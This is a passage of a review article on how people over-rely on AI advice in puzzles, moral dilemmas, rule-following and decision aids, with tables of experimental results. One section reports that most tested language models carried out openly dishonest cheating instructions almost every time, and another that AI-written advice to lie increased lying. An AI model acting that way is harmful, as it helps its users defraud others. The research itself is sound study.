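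Time pressure did not clearly make people more willing to follow a wrong answer. They did so 72.3 per cent of the time with a time limit and 74.6 per cent without one. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis, time pressure did favour surrender (following the wrong answer) over offloading (correcting it), but the estimate is very imprecise. The ratio of surrender to offloading can also rise merely because fewer people finish the puzzle in time.

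The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would reduce over-reliance. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct AI answers slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so under-reliance did not increase.

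Accuracy improved in every condition:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Control group | Paid, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI answer right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI answer wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

As the first row shows, payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so wrong advice still left them 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points in the control group. The unaided scores come from one question per person, and the difference between the two gaps may be chance. But nothing in the table suggests that payment and feedback reduced the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice.

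Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which of the two helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that feedback is essential for learning how good an adviser is. In its four experiments, participants adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they learned the correct answers. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

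### Giving up on "I don't know"

People who lack a good answer can also decline to give one, but Shaw and Nave did not measure this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test how AI advice affects this choice. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, because LLMs learn mostly from text, where such details rarely appear. Step 3.5 Flash, the LLM in the experiments, got nearly all the questions wrong. For example, when asked which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, it answered a Fiat 500 instead of a blue Toyota Aygo.

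Participants could always leave a question blank or say they did not know. Some groups in the later experiments gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The table gives the average share of questions in each group.

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
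|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned correct answers that they knew or could have guessed. Without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent across the three experiments that measured it. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

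In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and the result was much the same as when people had to ask for it. This setup is the closest match to office software that shows unrequested suggestions.

Financial incentives only partly offset the harm from AI advice. They led people to ask for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in experiment 3, compared with 5.27 without incentives) and raised the share of correct answers with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. In experiments 3 and 4, they also raised the share of "I don't know" answers with AI by about 6 points, but it stayed far below the share without AI. The averages in experiment 3 imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

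Neither saving effort nor habit fully explains these results. Higher stakes helped, which a pure habit would not predict, but most of the effect of AI remained. The sums at stake were tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation might help more.

They also argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That goes too far, since the participants did not know it was wrong. Someone who has no idea what Monica drives, and whose experience of chatbots is mostly good, has a fair reason to accept "a Fiat 500". The rise in confidence is harder to excuse, because the questions were obscure and nothing in the experiment had shown participants that this system was accurate.

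### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

One remedy for an AI that always has an answer is to let it decline when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. Abstention might also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment.

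The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group was told that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, and then saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended a good one that the participant had not chosen.

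The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 30 per cent or so with the highest self-ratings, 38.2 per cent switched to the recommended option if the AI had always advised, and 53.3 per cent if it had sometimes declined. Among everyone else, the share who switched fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, which could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not explain the difference between the two groups.

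Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice more than it increased acceptance. Among self-rated experts who had started with a poor option, willingness to switch fell from 56.7 to 41.4 per cent during the experiment when the AI always advised, but did not fall when it sometimes declined to advise. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view, and self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined. They estimate, however, that lower effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

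Accepting more advice did no harm in this experiment because all the advice was sound. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same change could make confident people over-rely on it, because they might assume that an AI that sometimes declines to answer must be right when it does answer. A real system would decline when its answer was uncertain rather than at random, so its remaining advice should be better and some of the extra acceptance should be reasonable. Participants also had to choose one of the options, so the experiment cannot show whether seeing an AI decline to answer makes people more willing to admit that they don't know.

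### From puzzles to working life

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy in areas such as risk assessment. Their data support this. If participants had behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, they would have scored higher with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would have scored about 69 per cent, while anyone who simply copied it would have scored 95 per cent. Most of that gap would come from participants who never opened the chat or who rejected correct answers.

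Researchers planted errors in the AI advice far more often than current systems make errors on such questions. Current models easily solve puzzles like the bat and ball. When Marcoccia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their film questions in July 2026, the models were frequently right on most of them, although all three failed on Monica's car. The experiments therefore show how people respond when an AI is wrong, but provide little evidence of how often AI advice makes people worse off.

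People may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when fewer images contain one. In one version of the task, they missed more than half when only 10 per cent of the images contained a target. The task did not involve AI advice, but it resembles an auditor's search for the one wrong figure in 50. If the same pattern holds with AI advice, the follow rates in these experiments may be too low for a system that is nearly always right.

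The participants were also members of the public who knew little about the questions. An auditor who values patents every week starts from a much stronger position than someone who gets 46 per cent of trick questions right. If the auditor is right 98 times in 100 and the AI 95 times, always copying the AI adds three errors per hundred decisions, but a novice would make fewer errors by copying it. Knowledge may also protect people from bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, advisers were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones only when participants were already confident of the truth. Trials that planted errors in advice to physicians test this protection more directly.

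Workplaces differ from these experiments in ways that could make professionals either more or less likely to catch bad advice. Professionals can usually consult a file or a colleague, while Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Professionals also have more at stake than 20 cents. But the remedy that worked best in these experiments included telling people after every answer whether they were right, and few workplaces can do that. A lawyer may wait months to learn whether a piece of advice was sound, and an auditor may never find out what the patent was worth.

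## Experiments on AI advice in moral and rule-following decisions

Moral decisions often have no agreed right answer, so studies of AI advice on them mostly measure how closely people's judgements follow the advice. Related experiments test how people act when an AI sets a rule for them, or when they delegate a task to an AI that can cheat on their behalf. Results from one kind of experiment may not hold for the others, because advice leaves the decision to the person, a rule tells them what to do, and delegation lets the AI act for them.

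### The footbridge dilemma with and without reasons

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment also tested whether the stated source of the advice matters. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a "moral advisor". The table compares these participants with the ChatGPT groups by the share of each group that judged it right to push the stranger off the bridge.

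| Named source | Argument given | Advice in favour | Advice against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Neither the source nor the argument made a difference that Krügel and colleagues could distinguish from chance.

For both sources, the gap was slightly wider without the argument, and the groups were large enough that a big benefit from giving reasons would probably have shown up. People therefore seem to have deferred to the "moral advisor" as readily as to ChatGPT, though they may instead have thought of the usual arguments themselves. But ChatGPT's arguments were only a few sentences long, and better ones might have persuaded more people.

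After giving their judgement, participants rated the adviser's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice, both from 0 to 6. Among those who followed advice that came with an argument, ChatGPT scored lower than the "moral advisor" on authority (2.79 against 3.19), but its advice scored higher on plausibility (4.31 against 3.79), although the wording was the same. Krügel and colleagues think people accepted the advice first and justified it afterwards, and that they called ChatGPT's advice plausible because they could not credit a chatbot with moral authority. A simpler explanation is that people expected little of a chatbot in early 2023 and rated its advice more generously when it made sense.

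On either reading, people's own accounts are a poor guide to what influenced them. Participants found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one, but they did not follow it more often. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023) that people underestimate how much such advice influences them. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 per cent of participants in that earlier experiment said the advice had not affected their answers.

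Every participant received advice, so the experiment cannot show which direction of advice had more effect. Most people in other surveys oppose pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice in favour changed more minds. But *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) tested nine dilemmas about sacrificing people and included a comparison group that received no advice. Advice against the sacrifice reliably changed decisions, while advice in favour had little effect. The 70 to 78 per cent who endorsed the push are therefore weak evidence that an AI could easily talk people into approving of harm.

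### Everyday dilemmas and what "not blindly" means

Landes and colleagues chose dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for the selfish option and four for the unselfish one. Participants, all in the UK, marked their judgement on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish).

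In the first study, 189 people judged six such dilemmas, with advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as somewhat more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but advice under his name was no more persuasive.

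The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. For example, when one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Finally, everyone read sensible advice, supposedly from the same system, on the dilemma they had judged at the start, and then judged it again.

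Participants certainly noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38. Yet the useless version was just as persuasive once it gave sensible advice:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Average shift after selfish advice | Average shift after unselfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18 points towards selfish | 6 points towards unselfish |
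| Useless | 18 points towards selfish | 11 points towards unselfish |

In the third study, 663 people used the good version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. One group read good reasons for the advice. A second group read only the recommendation, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to keep the text equally long. A third group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated at a low price.

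The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the unselfish direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it.

The words "not blindly" in Landes and colleagues' title refer to this response to absurd advice. People rejected advice if something was obviously wrong with it, but they do not seem to have cared whether the reasons were good. The researchers describe this as a rule of thumb that the advice "seems good enough". An employee who asks a chatbot about accepting football tickets from a supplier would presumably ignore an answer about sentient laptops, but might follow "Yes, that's fine" as readily as a careful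 explanation of the gift policy. This check offers little protection against typical LLM mistakes, which are fluent and sound reasonable.

The third study was not precise enough to show that good reasons add nothing. By a rough calculation from its published figures, they could have added as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation. Landes and colleagues ran the second and third studies on two dilemmas for which advice had clearly worked in the first, so the typical effect on everyday dilemmas may be smaller.

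The results also showed only one of the two signs of deference that Landes and colleagues had proposed. A bare recommendation worked about as well as a reasoned one, but people's opinion of the adviser made no difference. They conclude that people defer to advice that looks competent, whatever they think of its source. This stretches the idea of deference, since the adviser's standing no longer matters. The recommendation may instead have drawn attention to one option, or participants, asked the same question twice, may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a change.

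### Cadets with conflicting recommendations

Participants in these experiments had known their adviser for a few minutes at most. *Robots in the moral loop*, by contrast, describes 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre, as part of a course on military strategy. The adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. It was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

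At the end of the course, the cadets faced an invented war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. They had five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After each cadet made a first choice, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. The cadets chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die, and the cadets made a final choice.

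The first recommendation changed the answers of 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent), at almost the same rate whether it came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and 16 ended with their original answer. Some cadets who had resisted the first recommendation also changed their answer after the second. Everyone who changed at that stage moved towards protecting civilians.

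*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) calls this a "moral rebound", in which people give way to an adviser and then reassert their own values, but the experiment cannot distinguish a rebound from simply following the latest advice. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, and the second recommendation pointed back towards that view, so a cadet who followed it would have made the same choices as one who returned to a conviction. About a third of the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at first, which is some evidence against a pure rebound. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order would have helped to settle the question.

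The cadets' written explanations changed along with the advice. After the second recommendation, the share mentioning minimising total deaths fell from 49 to 22 per cent, while the share mentioning protecting civilians rose from 33 to 57 per cent. No more than 8 per cent said at either point that they were just following the adviser. The recommendations may have reminded cadets of considerations they cared about, in which case they were responding to reasons. Or they may have changed their answers first and found reasons later, as Krügel and colleagues suspect their own participants did.

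About half the cadets did not change their position after the first recommendation, and many of them cited a soldier's duty to bear the risks of war. One who moved only part of the way wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster". Firm convictions seem to have limited the adviser's influence, and these cadets had also had some training in ethical decisions. The comparison between robot and human advisers is less certain because a group of 21 is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Three months together also did not guarantee much of a bond, as one cadet with a human adviser could not remember who it was.

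Professionals may also get conflicting recommendations at the same time, for example from a chatbot and a colleague. When Wolff presented AI and human advice side by side, people who saw a disagreement relied on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, and did not systematically prefer either source. In another of Wolff's experiments, people who had already decided often changed their minds when advice opposed their choice, whether it came from an AI or a person.

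### Obeying a rule set by an AI

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people would obey a pointless rule if it came from ChatGPT. The 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one.

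Half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 64.3 per cent of them obeyed it. The others read that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it, and 63.9 per cent obeyed. Suri and colleagues had expected people to obey the human more often. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. The rates were similar even though participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale).

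The experiment shows that attributing the rule to ChatGPT did not reduce obedience, but it does not show that ChatGPT has much authority of its own. Participants knew that researchers had put the rule on the screen, and in an earlier experiment with the same task, 58 per cent obeyed a rule that the experimenters themselves had set. People may obey because they are taking part in a study and the instructions contain a rule.

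Other people's disapproval of breaking the rule had a clearer effect. Participants also said whether they would obey the rule at different levels of disapproval, knowing that their answers could affect their pay. About 44 per cent would obey it if at most a fifth of other people disapproved of breaking it, compared with between 74 and 80 per cent if more than four fifths disapproved. This suggests that in a company that lets software issue instructions, employees' respect for a rule depends more on their colleagues' attitudes than on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

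### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

The coin task rewards disobedience but involves no lying. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used a task in which people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the reports of a large honest group should average about 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in the group lied.

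The researchers recruited 367 people to write advice for others who would do the task. Some writers earned a bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others if a reader reported a six. The researchers used these texts to train GPT-J, a language model that is very small by current standards, to write similar advice. They screened the human and AI texts the same way and picked 20 of each kind. New participants then each read one text before reporting their roll. Some knew whether an AI or a person had written it, and a comparison group read no advice.

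Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest did not increase honesty. AI-written and human-written advice had similar effects, and knowing the source made no difference. Disclosure therefore did not reduce the effect of advice to lie, although it is a popular safeguard and the EU AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure may still be worth having for other reasons.

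Leib and colleagues point to earlier research in which people break rules for profit as long as they can justify it to themselves. Advice to lie gives them a justification and someone to share the blame, while advice to be honest offers nothing comparable to a person who wants the money. If this explanation is right, people accept the advice that suits them rather than deferring to whatever an adviser recommends. Landes and colleagues' second study gives this some support, since selfish advice changed answers more than unselfish advice did (by an average of 22 points against 15, counting moves in either direction). However, participants started on the unselfish side of the scale, so they had more room to move towards the selfish end.

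A company chatbot that reminds staff to act with integrity may therefore achieve very little, while one that supplies an excuse could do real harm. This applies to general appeals to honesty, which the experiment tested. Telling employees the rule could still help those who want to comply but don't know that a gift needs approval.

### Handing the task to an AI

People can also avoid telling a lie themselves by having an AI do the reporting. This differs from over-reliance because the person gets the dishonest result they wanted, rather than accepting a mistaken answer.

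Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a die-roll task and a tax evasion game to study whether people cheat more when they delegate to AI. Rahwan reports in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that about 5 per cent of people cheated when they reported the die rolls themselves. About 25 per cent did so when they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report, and over 80 per cent when they could set a goal such as "maximize profit". A vague goal lets people benefit from a lie without asking the machine to tell one.

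The AI systems also carried out openly dishonest instructions more readily than people did. Human agents complied fully only 25 to 40 per cent of the time, whereas three of the four language models in one test complied in 98 per cent of cases. Those models are out of date, and current ones may refuse more often. But the temptation to give vague instructions doesn't depend on the model, and a manager who tells an AI agent to "get the best price" may still prefer not to ask how it does so.

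### From games and dilemmas to decisions at work

In Landes and colleagues' third study, participants answered by moving a slider from −50 to 50, which committed them to nothing. Among those who read good reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, still on the side of keeping the promise to the uncle. Some individuals may have crossed to the other side, but for many people the advice probably weakened a judgement without reversing it. An employee offered football tickets has to accept or decline, and a small loss of conviction may not change that choice.

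The coin and die tasks involve small amounts of real money. Someone who gives up $1.20 to obey a pointless rule might not give up a bonus. But rules at work usually have a purpose and often a penalty for breaking them, both of which should increase obedience. Employers therefore can't use these experiments to estimate what share of staff would obey an instruction from an AI.

Rahwan defends the die-roll task on the grounds that behaviour in it predicts fare dodging, skipping work and deceptive sales practices. This is a good reason to take the task seriously as a measure of dishonesty, but weaker support for assuming that advice would have similar effects in the workplace. A task can predict which salespeople are likely to deceive customers without showing that a chatbot could persuade an honest salesperson to do so.

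The advice in these experiments also arrived unrequested and took one side. In practice, employees decide whether to ask an AI and how to describe the situation. Someone who wants permission can leave out facts that count against it, or ask again until the answer is yes. General chatbots may also be less likely to take a side than the advice used in the experiments. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their results, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either option. The experiments more closely resemble the use of a company's own assistant, which has instructions to apply the gift policy and will usually give a definite answer.

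None of the participants were making decisions in a job they held, and even the cadets were students with an average age of 19. An experienced compliance officer knows the rules, has seen similar cases and may have to defend the decision to a regulator, who is unlikely to accept a chatbot's advice as sufficient justification. Having to give reasons could make people pay more attention to the reasons they receive. Landes and colleagues suspect that complicated professional dilemmas, such as those in medical ethics, might instead make people defer more. These experiments did not test either possibility.

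The finding most likely to hold at work is that labelling advice as AI-generated does not make people more careful with it. It appeared in experiments involving trolleys, laptops and dice, which differ enough that a flaw in one is unlikely to explain it. However, the human advisers in these experiments had little power over the participants. Most were strangers, and one was a philosopher who appeared only as a name on the screen. A manager who decides on promotions may well influence people more than any of these advisers or an AI would.

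## Experiments comparing AI questions with AI answers

An AI can withhold its own valuation and ask only what supports the auditor's figure, or it can give its valuation and ask a question about it. The first approach leaves the auditor no AI valuation to over-rely on, but also deprives them of a figure that is usually right. The second provides that figure, but the question has to make the auditor examine the AI's figure more closely than they otherwise would.

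### Questions in place of answers

Much of the later work builds on *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), by Valdemar Danry and three colleagues. They created an AI that helped people judge whether a claim followed from the reason given for it. It turned the argument into a question instead of giving a verdict. A question might read, "If crime rose after the mayor took office, does it follow that the mayor caused the rise?"

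MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* summarises an experiment with 210 participants. Some received questions from an AI, some received the AI's recommendation with an ordinary explanation, and some received no help. Those who received questions were the best at recognising flawed arguments and felt a stronger need to check the information elsewhere.

The AI withheld its verdict but still did part of the evaluation by picking out the link that people should examine. The wording "Does it follow?" also tends to invite the answer "no", so some of the gain could come from people becoming more suspicious of every argument, including sound ones. An auditor who started to doubt every figure would likewise catch more of the wrong ones.

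### Four kinds of help with everyday decisions

The largest comparison comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US who worked through a series of short problems in August 2025. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups:

- One group had no AI.
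- One could open a chat with "Pip", a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, if they wished.
- One had to send Pip at least one message before answering each problem.
- One also had to message Pip, but BIT had told this version to ask questions and not give solutions.

The instructions for the reflective version suggested open questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" They also allowed it to explain common decision-making traps.

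BIT tested four well-known biases. For each one, half the participants saw one version of a problem and half saw another. The difference between the versions should not have affected their choices, so the gap between the two groups' choices measures the bias.

In the sunk-cost problem, a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room at the library that cost nothing. Some participants read that the club had paid a non-refundable $300, and others that it had paid $30 and owed the rest. In the outcome-bias problem, a taxi driver had taken a route to the airport that makes drivers late 11 per cent of the time, rather than one that makes them late 15 per cent. The passenger either caught or missed the flight, and participants chose a route for the next trip.

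In the anchoring problem, participants guessed how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900) after saying whether the number was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000. The decoy problem offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included both online and print. Half the participants also saw a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one. Hardly anyone should want the print-only subscription, but it can make the combined one look like a bargain.

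BIT added two trolley dilemmas. In one, a passenger called Denise can switch a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. The other is a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which Frank can shove a large man in front of the train.

| Size of the gap | No AI | Optional AI | Answering AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (choosing the hotel) | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
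| Outcome bias (choosing the slower-record route) | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring (median guess) | 24,000 births | 10,000 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |
| Decoy (abandoning the cheap subscription) | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Trolley (approving the switch but not the shove) | 71 points | 66 points | 67 points | 56 points |

The AI that gave answers clearly reduced sunk-cost, outcome and anchoring effects. All three effects were also smaller with the reflective AI, but those differences could be due to chance.

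These results are weaker evidence against questions than they seem, because the AI knew the right answer to all three problems and people who simply copied it would show no bias. If Pip told everyone to choose the library, the gap between the two versions would shrink even if nobody understood why past spending shouldn't count. The anchoring result mostly shows that asking for a fact works better than guessing it. A well-chosen question could have helped there too, by leading people to calculate that about 340 million people who live about 80 years each imply roughly 12,000 births a day. A general question about assumptions would not lead many people to that calculation.

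The sunk-cost problem is flawed too, because a club that has paid $300 can use the hotel at no further cost, while a club that has paid $30 still owes $270. Someone who slightly preferred the hotel would have a good reason to answer the two versions differently, so part of the 29-point gap may not be bias.

The decoy problem shows the effect of bad AI answers. When people used the answering AI, adding the useless third option drew 30 per cent of them away from the cheaper subscription, three times as many as without AI. When BIT tested Pip on the problem, the AI could correctly explain how a decoy works and then recommend the option the decoy was there to promote. Without the decoy, it could wrongly warn people that the more expensive subscription was a trick. The reflective AI also made the decoy effect somewhat larger, but that increase could have been due to chance.

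### What "more consistent" meant in the trolley dilemmas

BIT found that only the reflective AI narrowed the gap between people's judgements of the two trolley dilemmas, among those who considered the switch before the shove. BIT suggests that the AI's questions led them to notice how similar the dilemmas are.

In BIT's regression results, approval of switching the train hardly moved, from about 85 per cent without AI to 83 per cent with the reflective version, while approval of shoving the man rose from about 14 to about 27 per cent. People therefore became more consistent mainly because more of them approved of shoving the man. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would welcome it. A follower of Kant would object that the two cases deserve different answers, because Frank uses the man as a mere means of stopping the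 train and Denise does not.

It is also not entirely clear from the labels in BIT's results whether these figures compare two answers from the same people or the first answers of two separate groups. Only a comparison of the same people's answers would show that individuals became more consistent.

BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone two new problems, one with a decoy among gym memberships and one with a sunk cost, a cinema ticket for a film with terrible reviews. The four groups showed no significant differences in either bias, so people who had received good advice about the hotel room were no better at ignoring the price of the ticket a few minutes later. The reflective AI did no better, but it had not clearly reduced either bias while people were using it. Advocates of questions claim that people practise a skill by answering them, but one short session gave no sign of this.

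### Why the drop-outs matter

The completion rate was 94 per cent without AI, 83 per cent with the optional AI, 70 per cent with the answering AI and 65 per cent with the reflective AI. Pip took up to 10 seconds to reply, and the compulsory chats raised the typical completion time from about six minutes to nearly ten.

Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in them. Suppose that each group starts with 100 people and the questions have no effect, but 29 more people give up on the reflective AI, leaving 65 in that group and 94 in the other. If those extra 29 are impatient people who answer on instinct, the remaining 65 will be more careful on average than the 94, and the questions will appear to have reduced bias. If they are instead confident people who dislike being led through a problem they have already solved, the questions will look worse than they are.

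People who finished BIT's experiment were younger than those who dropped out, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. Half of the finishers in the reflective AI group had used LLMs before, compared with 42 per cent in the group without AI. BIT recalculated its results on the assumption that the dropouts would have given the answers least favourable to its findings, and found that some effects could shrink a lot or even reverse.

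The comparison between answers and questions is more reliable than the comparison of either with no AI, because similar shares of the answering and reflective groups dropped out (30 and 35 per cent) and the two groups took almost exactly the same time. BIT reports a direct test between the two AIs on outcome bias, in which the answering AI did significantly better. It is fairly safe to conclude that a competent answer beat general questions on a problem with a clear solution. How much either helps compared with thinking alone is much less certain.

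### Making people think before they accept an answer

Designers who want to keep the AI's answer usually start from cognitive forcing. The best-known evidence for it comes from *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also set out the rule-of-thumb theory. They tested three methods: making people decide before they saw the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. These methods reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

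Those methods create an opportunity to think and leave people to use it. A reflective question goes further by suggesting what to think about. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested this with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. They worked on 24 multiple-choice problems about logic, data and the credibility of claims. A third of them worked alone. The others first chose an answer, then discussed the problem with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) for up to three turns and gave a final answer. Half of those who used ChatGPT also had to answer three questions before finalising:

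- What was their own reason for their answer, before relying on the AI?
- Which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence and not just on fluent writing?
- What would make them reject the recommendation?

Students' final answers matched ChatGPT's wrong recommendations 62.4 per cent of the time without these questions and 39.7 per cent with them. All the students had committed to an answer before opening the chat, so substantial over-reliance remained despite this form of cognitive forcing, and the questions reduced it.

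That is a large effect for three fixed questions, which need no special software. But Ren's figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports that students without the questions gave the same final answer as ChatGPT on 59 per cent of problems. Since ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of them, at most 51 per cent of these students' final answers could have been right, yet their reported accuracy is 72.4 per cent. The figures for the students who answered the questions have the same problem. An error rate of one third is also surprisingly high for a 2026 model on short multiple-choice problems. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is better treated as a sign that such questions can help than as an estimate of how much.

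The questions may also have worked by warning students, since asking what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation hints that it may deserve rejection. A comparison group that read a plain warning, such as "ChatGPT is sometimes wrong", would have shown whether the questions had any effect beyond that of a warning.

### Questions about the user's own reasoning

Ren's students all answered the same questions, regardless of what they had been thinking. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that examines each user's argument and asks about its weak points. It resembles the reflection machine that Haselager and colleagues proposed for doctors. The system falls between asking questions and giving answers, because it never reveals its own overall prediction but does give its assessment of the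 user's evidence.

Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price. They chose a price band, ticked the features that had led them to it, and stated how confident they were. A statistical model trained on past sales then worked out how its own confidence in the user's answer would change with one more piece of evidence:

$$\Delta = P(\text{user's answer} \mid \text{user's evidence plus one feature}) - P(\text{user's answer} \mid \text{user's evidence})$$

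Suppose a user predicts a high price because the house is large. Based on size alone, the model gives that answer a 60 per cent chance. Including the poor kitchen lowers the chance to 45 per cent, so Δ is −0.15. The system treats any change of more than 0.04 in either direction as important, so it asks how the user's confidence would change if they added the kitchen to their argument. The user answers with a slider, then sees the model's figure and the corresponding figure from the sales records, and may revise the prediction.

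To find weak evidence, the system also removes one feature at a time and checks whether its confidence in the user's answer rises. Finally, it shows the features that best support a different price band and asks how likely that band seems based on those features alone.

Tian and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary AI recommendation that came with an explanation and a confidence score. The 402 participants included a group that worked without AI. The model was right about 8 in every 10 houses that participants saw.

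| | AI recommendation | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20.2% | 28.1% |

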